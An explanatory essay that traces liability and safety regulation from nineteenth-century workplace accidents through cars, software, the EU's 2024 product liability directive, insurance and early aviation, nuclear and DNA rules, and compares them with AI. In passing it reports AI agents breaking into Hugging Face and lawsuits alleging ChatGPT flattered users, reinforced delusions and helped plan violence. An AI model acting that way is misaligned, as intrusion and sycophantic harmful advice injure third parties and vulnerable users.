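In 1837 an English court rejected a claim by Charles Priestley, a butcher's assistant who broke his thigh when his employer's overloaded van gave way. The judge, Lord Abinger, feared that servants would otherwise sue their masters over a damp bed. Five years later the highest court in Massachusetts ruled against Nicholas Farwell, a railroad engineer who lost a hand because another employee set a switch wrongly. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned that Farwell's wages already paid him for the danger, and that employees were well placed to watch each other. An engineer could hardly watch a switchman miles away, but other American courts adopted the rule.

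Employers came to rely on three defenses:

- **Fellow servant:** the employer did not have to pay if another employee's carelessness caused the accident.
- **Assumption of risk:** a worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job had accepted it.
- **Contributory negligence:** a worker whose own carelessness played a part got nothing.

In a large factory, an employer's lawyer could blame almost any accident on another employee. Unions therefore spent years trying to get rid of employers' legal defenses (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*). Seven states had laws limiting these defenses outside the railroads in 1900, and 23 did by 1911. Many of these laws were compromises. An 1887 Massachusetts law stopped counting supervisors as fellow servants but capped damages for an injury at $4,000. New York passed a weak law in 1902,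 and its courts undid most of it within about a year.

In Washington State, judges themselves expanded employers' liability for factory accidents. In 1902 the state's Supreme Court decided that an employer who had left a machine unguarded could not escape liability by arguing that the worker knew it was unguarded. The legislature then required "proper" safeguards, and in 1905 it softened the word to "reasonable." The court interpreted "reasonable" to mean every safeguard necessary to prevent accidents. This came close to strict liability, because an accident was itself a sign that a safeguard was missing. The court heard six cases on employers' liability in 1904, 35 in 1905 and 53 in 1910. The insurance rate for a new factory with every safety device rose from $0.45 to $1.50 per $100 of payroll.

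Nationally, the number of state supreme court decisions on workplace accidents outside the railroads also rose, from 154 in 1900 to 490 in 1911. Fishback and Kantor interpret the increase as a sign of uncertainty, because people who can predict how a court will rule usually settle.

Workers' compensation replaced these lawsuits with fixed benefits, which employers paid for every accident at work, whoever was at fault. In return, workers gave up the right to sue for negligence. Some employers had tried to arrange this privately, but courts refused to enforce contracts in which workers gave up the right to sue before an accident. Twenty-eight states had written that rule into statute, so employers who wanted this arrangement needed a new law.

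The courts also delayed workers' compensation. New York passed a compulsory law for dangerous jobs in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down in March 1911, in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*, for taking employers' property without due process. Most other states got around the ruling by making the system voluntary, though an employer who stayed out lost all three defenses. Fourteen states had enacted laws before 1913, and another 18 did so by the end of 1916. Missouri's legislature passed its first law in 1919, but voters did not approve one until 1926. The main wave of laws came in 1911, 69 years after Farwell's case in 1842, and the last state, Mississippi, enacted its law in 1948, 106 years after the case.

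### Why the states acted when they did

Fishback and Kantor compared early and late adopters using conditions in about 1910:

| | Adopted before 1913 | Adopted 1913–1916 | Adopted after 1916 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had limited employers' defenses | 64% | 56% | 25% |
| Share of the workforce in manufacturing | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Share of factory workers in plants of over 500 | 30% | 22% | 18% |
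| Index of accident risk in manufacturing | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.98 |

The states that adopted workers' compensation early had the least dangerous mix of factories. Fishback and Kantor used a hazard model to separate the influences on when states adopted it. A law limiting employers' defenses raised a state's chance of adoption in any one year by 7.9 percentage points. Strong unions had the largest effect, and the danger of the work had almost none.

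Legislatures seem to have responded less to injuries than to the trouble injuries caused employers. Large manufacturers wanted predictable costs, and they could recover some of the expense of compensation by paying lower wages. For nonunion coal miners, lower wages canceled out the whole increase in expected benefits. Unions had seen how much of the insurance money went to lawyers and insurers, and in 1909 the American Federation of Labor switched from attacking employers' legal defenses to supporting workers' compensation. Insurers also gained. By 1920 they were collecting $114 million a year in premiums for the new coverage, against an estimated loss of $41.5 million on the old kind.

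Part of this evidence is thin, because court cases rose by 52 to 64 percent in the typical state that adopted by 1916 and by 48 percent in the later ones. That difference is small, so the case for legal uncertainty depends heavily on the model. But it fits the sequence of events, since employers had been comfortable with the negligence system for sixty years and turned against it within about a decade of starting to lose cases.

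### Cars and the right to sue the manufacturer

A person injured by a product faced a different obstacle, privity of contract. In 1842 Lord Abinger's court heard a claim by a mail coach driver who was lamed when his coach broke down. The driver could not sue the man responsible for keeping the coach in repair, because that man had a contract with the Postmaster General but not with him. Abinger thought any other rule would allow unlimited lawsuits.

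American judges followed this rule but made an exception for products such as poison that were dangerous by nature. In 1873 a New York court declined to extend the exception to a steam boiler that exploded and damaged a neighbor's property. The court held that the makers owed a duty only to the paper company that bought the boiler.

Cars made this a problem for millions of people. Manufacturers sold through dealers, so a driver had a contract with the dealer who sold the car but not with the company that built it. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wheel on his Buick collapsed because its wooden spokes were rotten or weak. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not tested it properly. The trial judge dismissed MacPherson's suit, but an appeals court revived it in 1912. He then won a verdict, which the state's highest court upheld in 1916.

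Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a manufacturer must take care with any product that will probably endanger people if made badly, provided the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. He presented this as the old rule about poison, applied to modern conditions. He argued that precedents from the age of the stagecoach did not fit the way people now traveled.

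*MacPherson v. Buick* came twenty years after American companies began selling cars, which is fairly quick. But it was law only in New York. Massachusetts did not follow until 1946, and Mississippi did not until 1966.

Even then, victims had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, which was difficult when all the evidence was inside the factory. In a 1944 case about an exploding soda bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products regardless of fault, since they could spread the cost over all their customers. His colleagues decided the case on narrower grounds. In 1960 New Jersey's highest court heard a case in which the steering had failed on a ten-day-old car, and refused to let Chrysler rely on small print that limited its responsibility to replacing faulty parts. Traynor wrote his rule into California law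 in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a home woodworking machine.

Strict liability then spread much faster than Cardozo's rule had. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes summaries of the law, included it in a 1965 volume, and most states adopted it within about a decade. Judges could cite the Institute's text, much as legislators could later copy California's data-breach law. *MacPherson* came 20 years after the first car sales in 1896, and *Greenman* came 67 years after them.

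### Why software companies seldom paid

Strict product liability was well established before most people had used a computer, but it rarely reached software, mainly because of contracts. Software companies license their programs on terms that disclaim most responsibility and limit damages to roughly the purchase price, and courts usually enforced these terms. In 2000, Washington State's Supreme Court upheld such a limit against a construction company that had used a program with a known bug to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. Forty years earlier, New Jersey's judges had rejected Chrysler's small print, partly because the victim was an ordinary consumer with a physical injury.

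Another reason is that most software failures cost money but injure nobody. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally leave purely financial losses to the contract between the parties, which here is the software license.

It was also unclear whether software was a product at all. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard a case about a guide to wild mushrooms whose readers had become so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and suggested in passing, without deciding the question, that software which fails to do its job might be. Where software controls a machine, the problem mostly disappears, because the victim can sue over the machine. In 2013, for example, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a crash that the plaintiffs blamed on the car's software.

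Settlements kept some of the best test cases away from the appeals courts. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors, and several died. The resulting suits settled, so they set no precedent.

Reasonable arguments support this leniency. All large programs contain errors, users combine programs in ways their developers could not have tested, and a volunteer who gives code away has no revenue to pay damages with. But it also meant that software companies faced less legal risk from their mistakes than toaster manufacturers did.

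### The European directive that covers software

The European Union has settled the question of whether software is a product by statute. Its first product liability directive, from 1985, did not mention software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces it and lists software among the things that count as products. It covers those that reach the market after December 8, 2026. (The original text had a date one day later, and a correction in May 2026 fixed it.)

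Liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after its release. Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after they sold the product. They are liable, however, if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary one, while the product was still under their control. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, so software companies lose the protection their licenses have given them.

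The rules on evidence may matter just as much. Suppose an update to a heating controller removes its temperature limit and the water scalds a child. The family must prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but the company has the logs. If the family's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over the relevant logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the controller was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

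The directive has large gaps. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. The most obvious danger of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, is that it will lose money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for these losses. The directive also exempts free software written outside any commercial activity.

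A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers might use this defense often, since they do not fully understand why their models behave as they do. The defense is weaker for a model that the developer still controls, because the relevant knowledge then includes what scientists learn during the period of control.

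National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that 3 of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4.

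An injured person cannot normally sue a private company under a directive alone. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law as closely to the directive as they can, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state. National laws may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed easier tests for when a victim faces too much difficulty, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

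The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. The directive applies from four years after that release and 41 years after the first directive of 1985.

### The EU's abandoned proposal on AI liability

On the same day in 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive. It would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It could have helped with claims that product liability does not cover, such as one against an employer whose hiring software discriminates. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

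The argument revived after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face would have no claim under the new product liability directive, which compensates only people. A company could also argue that it had not put an unreleased model on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be responsible for harm during testing and before commercial release.

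In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. A leading center-right member answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets obligations for companies and lets officials fine them, and the fines do not compensate victims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

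### Lawsuits over chatbots in the United States

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a Florida case. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

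The ruling came only 15 months after the death. But in January 2026, the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle. No appeals court reviewed the decision, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had sued in June, and private plaintiffs had already filed dozens of suits. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and is adding more.

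The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Under such laws, a state can usually win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. It may not need to establish that a chatbot is a product. The states have also recently succeeded with lawsuits about children's safety online. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement. A large group of states sued Meta in 2023, which suggests that even a successful suit of this kind takes about three years.

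Few of the legal questions about AI have a firm answer:

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Does EU product liability cover software, including AI? | Decided by the 2024 directive |
| What makes a model that keeps learning "defective"? | Left to the courts |
| Is a company responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer? | A Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that Air Canada was, in a small claim about a fare |
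| Is OpenAI liable for a false accusation that ChatGPT made up about a radio host? | A Georgia trial judge ruled in 2025 that it was not |
| Is a chatbot app a product in American law? | One federal trial judge let the claim proceed; the case settled |
| Did ChatGPT's design lead users to harm themselves or others? | Alleged by the states and in private suits |
| Did OpenAI mislead the public about ChatGPT's safety? | Alleged by the states |

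### What insurers have done

Fire insurers responded to electricity by writing wiring rules, but some insurers have responded to AI by trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, and it applies to almost any use of AI.

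One reason is that insurers lack past losses on which to base a price. Another is that many businesses use the same few models, so their losses could come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, like fires in separate towns, the total will very rarely exceed $13 million, which the insurer could easily cover. If they all come from a flaw in one shared model, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion, which could bankrupt it.

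Other insurers see a business opportunity. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI that fails to perform as promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that started out testing AI models, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before covering it, much as the Hartford company inspected boilers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, has published a standard and requires customers to pass an audit against it.

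These policies could improve safety if insurers charge careless firms more. But they mostly cover businesses that use AI, and a business that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Washington State, factory owners' premiums rose after courts began ruling against the owners. If AI insurance follows the same order, insurers will impose strict conditions after the important court decisions.

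### When liability deters useful work

More liability is not always better. The clearest evidence comes from medical implants, in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a draft of a study published in 2022. In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from selling Vitek polymer for the implants, about five cents' worth per device. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million.

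In a January 1993 letter to its customers, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont described the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. It stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers. Other suppliers also left the market, and in one survey about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Let *p* be the price of the material and 1 − *p* the quantity that implant makers buy. If each unit sold exposes the supplier to an expected legal cost *l*, and production costs nothing, the supplier's profit is:

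(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

The most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2, so the supplier sells (1 − *l*)/2 units. With no legal risk, it sells 0.5 units. At *l* = 0.5 it sells 0.25, and once *l* reaches 1 it sells nothing, because customers won't pay a price that covers the risk. A supplier with much larger markets elsewhere loses little by leaving, but the implant makers lose an essential material.

Galasso and Luo measured the damage by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. This kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both groups. They used software to search the patents for words such as "prosthesis," and treated a category as implants if at least 80 percent of its patents matched. They left out jaw and breast implants because failures of those products might themselves have discouraged inventors.

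After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to patenting of other devices, which had followed a similar trend until then. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy polymers from other suppliers. This makes it less likely that patients had simply lost confidence in implants. Polymer patenting did not fall, which is what the model predicts for a supplier with other markets.

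In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not subtract any benefit from preventing dangerous implants, so this is not the net cost of the liability.

The evidence does not show that liability generally suppresses invention. Galasso and Luo point out that the two earlier large studies, one of them their own, found that liability encouraged it. States that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice saw fewer new medical device patents, apparently because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later paper on lawsuits against device makers, found that sued firms and others in the same product categories introduced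 fewer new products. But it found no slowdown in patenting, and the lawsuits seemed to push firms toward safer devices.

The problem with implants was that the legal costs fell on DuPont, which could do little to prevent the injuries because it did not design the implants and was in no position to test them. Galasso and Luo think that AI start-ups could lose a large supplier in the same way. Like DuPont, a company that sells access to a general AI model serves thousands of businesses whose products it never sees, and it might refuse customers in medicine if each one paid little and brought a large legal risk.

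The comparison with DuPont is weaker on control, because an AI developer can test its model for dangerous medical advice, change the model's behavior and cut off a customer who misuses it. DuPont could do none of this with a polymer already inside a patient. The EU directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. That rule is easier to justify when the model is flawed than when someone uses it carelessly. Congress has also limited liability in advance, as it did with its 1957 cap for nuclear power, but a cap protects even the company that designed the dangerous part.

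## Technologies that were regulated early

In the United States, civil aviation, nuclear power and genetic engineering all had federal safety rules before they were in wide use. Historians of regulation tend to choose slower cases, because they often write about disasters that somebody should have prevented.

| Technology | First achieved | First federal safety rules | Gap | The industry at that point |
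|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Powered flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Regulations, 1926 | 23 years | A few small airlines, hardly any airports |
| Nuclear power | Reactor, 1942 | Licensing under the Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | 12 years | No private reactors |
| Recombinant DNA | Cloning experiment, 1973 | Research guidelines, 1976 | 3 years | No products on sale |

These rules came early in each technology's spread, but not always soon after its invention. The aviation rules came 23 years after the invention, longer than the 20 years between the first business computer and the first American standard on auditing computer systems.

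### Aviation: an industry that wanted rules

In late 1925 the United States was one of the few countries without a national policy on civil aviation. According to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, several bills had failed because manufacturers distrusted each other, the public suspected an "aviation trust" of profiteering in the First World War, and some politicians thought regulation belonged to the states.

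The airlines had commercial reasons to want a federal law, because the public doubted their safety and the airlines had no liability insurance. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's short biography of the first federal regulator, *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, companies with an interest in air transport pressed the government to set safety standards. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government," although Samuel Insull had asked for state regulation of electric companies in 1898.

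Two other events in 1925 helped. Congress opened airmail routes to private contractors, which attracted large investors. General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the government of criminal neglect after an airship crashed. President Calvin Coolidge responded by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. It heard 99 witnesses, reported in little more than a month, and recommended a civil aviation bureau.

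President Coolidge signed the *Air Commerce Act* on May 20, 1926. The Department of Commerce inspected its first aircraft that December and published regulations on December 31. These required licenses for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and for their pilots and mechanics. The department issued the first pilot's license in April 1927. It also built light and radio beacons for navigation.

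The first system had serious gaps. Federal licensing did not cover flights within a single state, and the department investigated accidents that its own work might have helped cause. Traffic control also fell behind as air travel grew after the Second World War. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress created a stronger Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, 32 years after the first law.

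### Nuclear power: licenses before private reactors

The US government could regulate nuclear power early because it owned the technology. A 1946 law gave it a near monopoly, run by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies in but required them to get a license for each reactor. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that Congress made this change mainly to stay ahead of other countries, since there was no urgent need for the energy.

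Licensing had two steps. A company received a construction permit if its plans gave "reasonable assurance" of safety, and an operating license once the AEC was satisfied with the finished plant. Building could therefore start before engineers had answered every safety question. The AEC judged each application separately, because nobody had enough experience to write universal standards. This was practical because there were few applicants. By August 1955, only five companies or groups had announced plans for a nuclear plant. Hiroshima had also made the danger obvious to the public.

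The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report.

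The following year, Congress made the experts' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but did not fight them, because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill the agency badly wanted.

### The Price-Anderson Act

That bill became the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as safety regulator. Private insurers offered up to $60 million in coverage per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a bad accident could cost much more than that. The head of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load the fuel until the insurance question was settled. General Electric threatened to stop work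 on a plant in Illinois.

The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped the companies' liability. There was no reliable way to estimate the damage from a nuclear accident, so Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check." Walker and Wellock think the Act was meant largely to promote the industry, although it also promised compensation to victims.

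Reactor owners now provide most of this cover themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor:

95 × $158 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

A surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay anything beyond that. Critics call the cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims might wait longer for compensation, or never get it, if they relied on ordinary lawsuits. Congress has extended the Act five times, most recently to 2065, so a measure meant to help start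 an industry is likely to last more than a century.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers work hard to price the risk at each nuclear site and seem to succeed. But the most expensive accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of only about $71 million, so the insurers' record is weak evidence of how well they would price a catastrophe.

### How the early regulator fell behind

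Utilities ordered four nuclear reactors in 1965 and 68 from 1966 to 1968. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by about 50 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970.

The reactors were also getting bigger. Many of the new designs were for 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. In a larger reactor, melting fuel might break through the containment building, so safety depended more on the emergency cooling system. The AEC had little evidence that this system worked, partly because it had moved money from safety research to developing a new type of reactor.

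In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that existing plants were unsafe. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, which damaged its credibility when they became public. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the AEC remained the main safety regulator until 1975.

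### Recombinant DNA: rules attached to research money

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different sources, often different species. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that an altered microbe could escape from a laboratory and spread resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes.

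In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied, despite protests. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most agreed that the work could resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) released guidelines on June 23, 1976, that took effect the same day (NIH 1976).

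The guidelines matched precautions to the danger of each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, which required ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on exit. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At the middle level of biological containment, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

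The NIH could act quickly because it funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold the money. Like the emergency team set up after the Morris worm, it did not need a new statute. The scientists also knew each other and were used to working with NIH committees. However, those who advised on the rules had a conflict of interest. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a 1976 hearing at which Roy Curtiss, a prominent researcher in the field, warned that people might think these advisers had a stake in the rules.

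Critics at the time also pointed out that privately funded research could escape the guidelines. The Commerce Department later confirmed, in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research. Legislators proposed various controls in the 1970s, but no federal bill became law. Local regulation did develop around Boston, and Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that it helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there.

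Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. This was fairly easy because the guidelines included a procedure for amending them. David Collingridge recommended this kind of decision, one that is easy to correct. But if the danger was always small, the episode is better evidence that a technology can develop under early rules than that such rules prevent disasters.

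### Drug law: rules after deaths

Medicines, by contrast, were on sale in the United States long before anyone had to show that they were safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts that the company's laboratory had checked only the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance. The product contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

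After considering a drug safety law for some time, Congress passed one in 1938. It required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had only 60 days to object, however, and companies did not have to prove that the drug worked.

Congress began requiring evidence that drugs were effective in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. The 1962 amendments also gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. Congress had passed the 1938 law one year after the sulfanilamide deaths, but took another 24 years to require proof of effectiveness.

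Each disaster had a single product to blame and victims the public could easily identify. Once people have died in such an event, Congress can act quickly, especially when a bill already exists.

### Which conditions AI meets

None of these technologies has as many uses as electricity or computing. A reactor or an airliner is large, expensive and easy to find, and most early DNA research took place in laboratories that depended on one agency. These technologies were also chosen because rules came early or Congress acted quickly after a disaster, so they cannot show how often early regulation happens.

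Frontier AI developers resemble the early nuclear companies most in that there are few of them. *Certified Safe* points out that few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which already cost more than $100 million each in 2024. A regulator could therefore examine every such model, as the AEC did with its first reactors. But if a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy and run it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, notes that this difficulty has no direct nuclear parallel.

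The government controlled nuclear technology before companies could use it and paid for most DNA research, whereas private companies lead AI development. The government could gain some of the same influence by buying AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends making audits a condition of government contracts, but this condition would matter less to a company with many private customers.

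The hazard of frontier AI is also less obvious than that of nuclear technology. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a visible failure, but it did not settle the argument about the danger the way Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

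AI companies have asked for rules, as the airlines did. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for requiring approval of frontier models. But the airlines needed regulation to win passengers and investors, while generative AI has spread quickly without it, so AI companies have much less to lose if no law passes.

Consolidated Edison would not start its nuclear reactor without more insurance, but AI developers have kept releasing models even though some insurers are excluding AI risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making insurance compulsory for developers of frontier models. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, and insurers would have to pool their resources to cover that liability. Trout expects the pool to inspect developers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do. He would set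 the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but he thinks raising it far beyond, say, $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful. The proposal requires a legislature to act first, so it does not show how oversight would begin without legislation.

Almost none of these conditions hold for firms that use AI but don't develop it. There are far too many of these firms to license individually. Most do not depend on public research money, and the harm they cause may look like an ordinary mistake, such as a wrongly rejected job application. Insurers' exclusions apply to these firms, but most can keep using AI without the cover. Hospitals and airlines already have regulators, who can extend existing rules to AI. In other industries, early oversight is more likely to come through the few developers than through the firms that use their models.

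## Estimates of the delay and how far to trust them

American standards bodies, regulators and courts responded to seven technologies on these dates:

| Technology | Start | First private standard | First binding rule | First general or effective rule | Change in liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1884 | 1826 | 1852 | 1838 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 1881 | 1884 | 1935 | – |
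| Cars | 1896 | – | 1966 | 1976 | 1916 |
| Aviation | 1903 | – | 1926 | 1958 | – |
| Nuclear power | 1942 | – | 1954 | 1975 | 1957 |
| Business computers | 1954 | 1974 | 2002 | 2018 | 2024 (EU) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1975 | 1976 | – | – |

A dash marks a missing date; the event may still have happened. Lags start at the first commercial use for steamboats, electricity, cars and computers, and at the first flight, reactor or cloning experiment for the others. The lags for this second group look longer because they start before anything was being sold.

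Several entries depend on a judgment about which law or change to count. Alabama passed a steamboat law in 1826, 12 years before the first federal one. The car entry is the first federal safety law, which Congress passed after road deaths rose in the 1950s and 1960s, but states had rules for drivers and equipment long before that. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975. Every state had a data-breach law by 2018.

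The 1852 steamboat law is the only general rule here whose effect researchers have separated from the existing trend. Car safety also improved after 1966, but better roads and medical care may explain part of the improvement. In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, Coglianese (2013) told a Senate subcommittee that federal regulators had about 50 car standards in place by 1976, and that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 5.7 in 1966 to 1.2 in 2009.

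### The range for each kind of institution

| Response | Shortest lag | Longest lag | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private standard | 1 year before the start (electricity) | 77 years (boilers) | 4 |
| First binding rule | 2 years (electricity) | 70 years (cars) | 7 |
| General or effective rule | 33 years (nuclear power) | 80 years (cars) | 6 |
| Change in liability | 15 years (nuclear power) | 70 years (software) | 4 |

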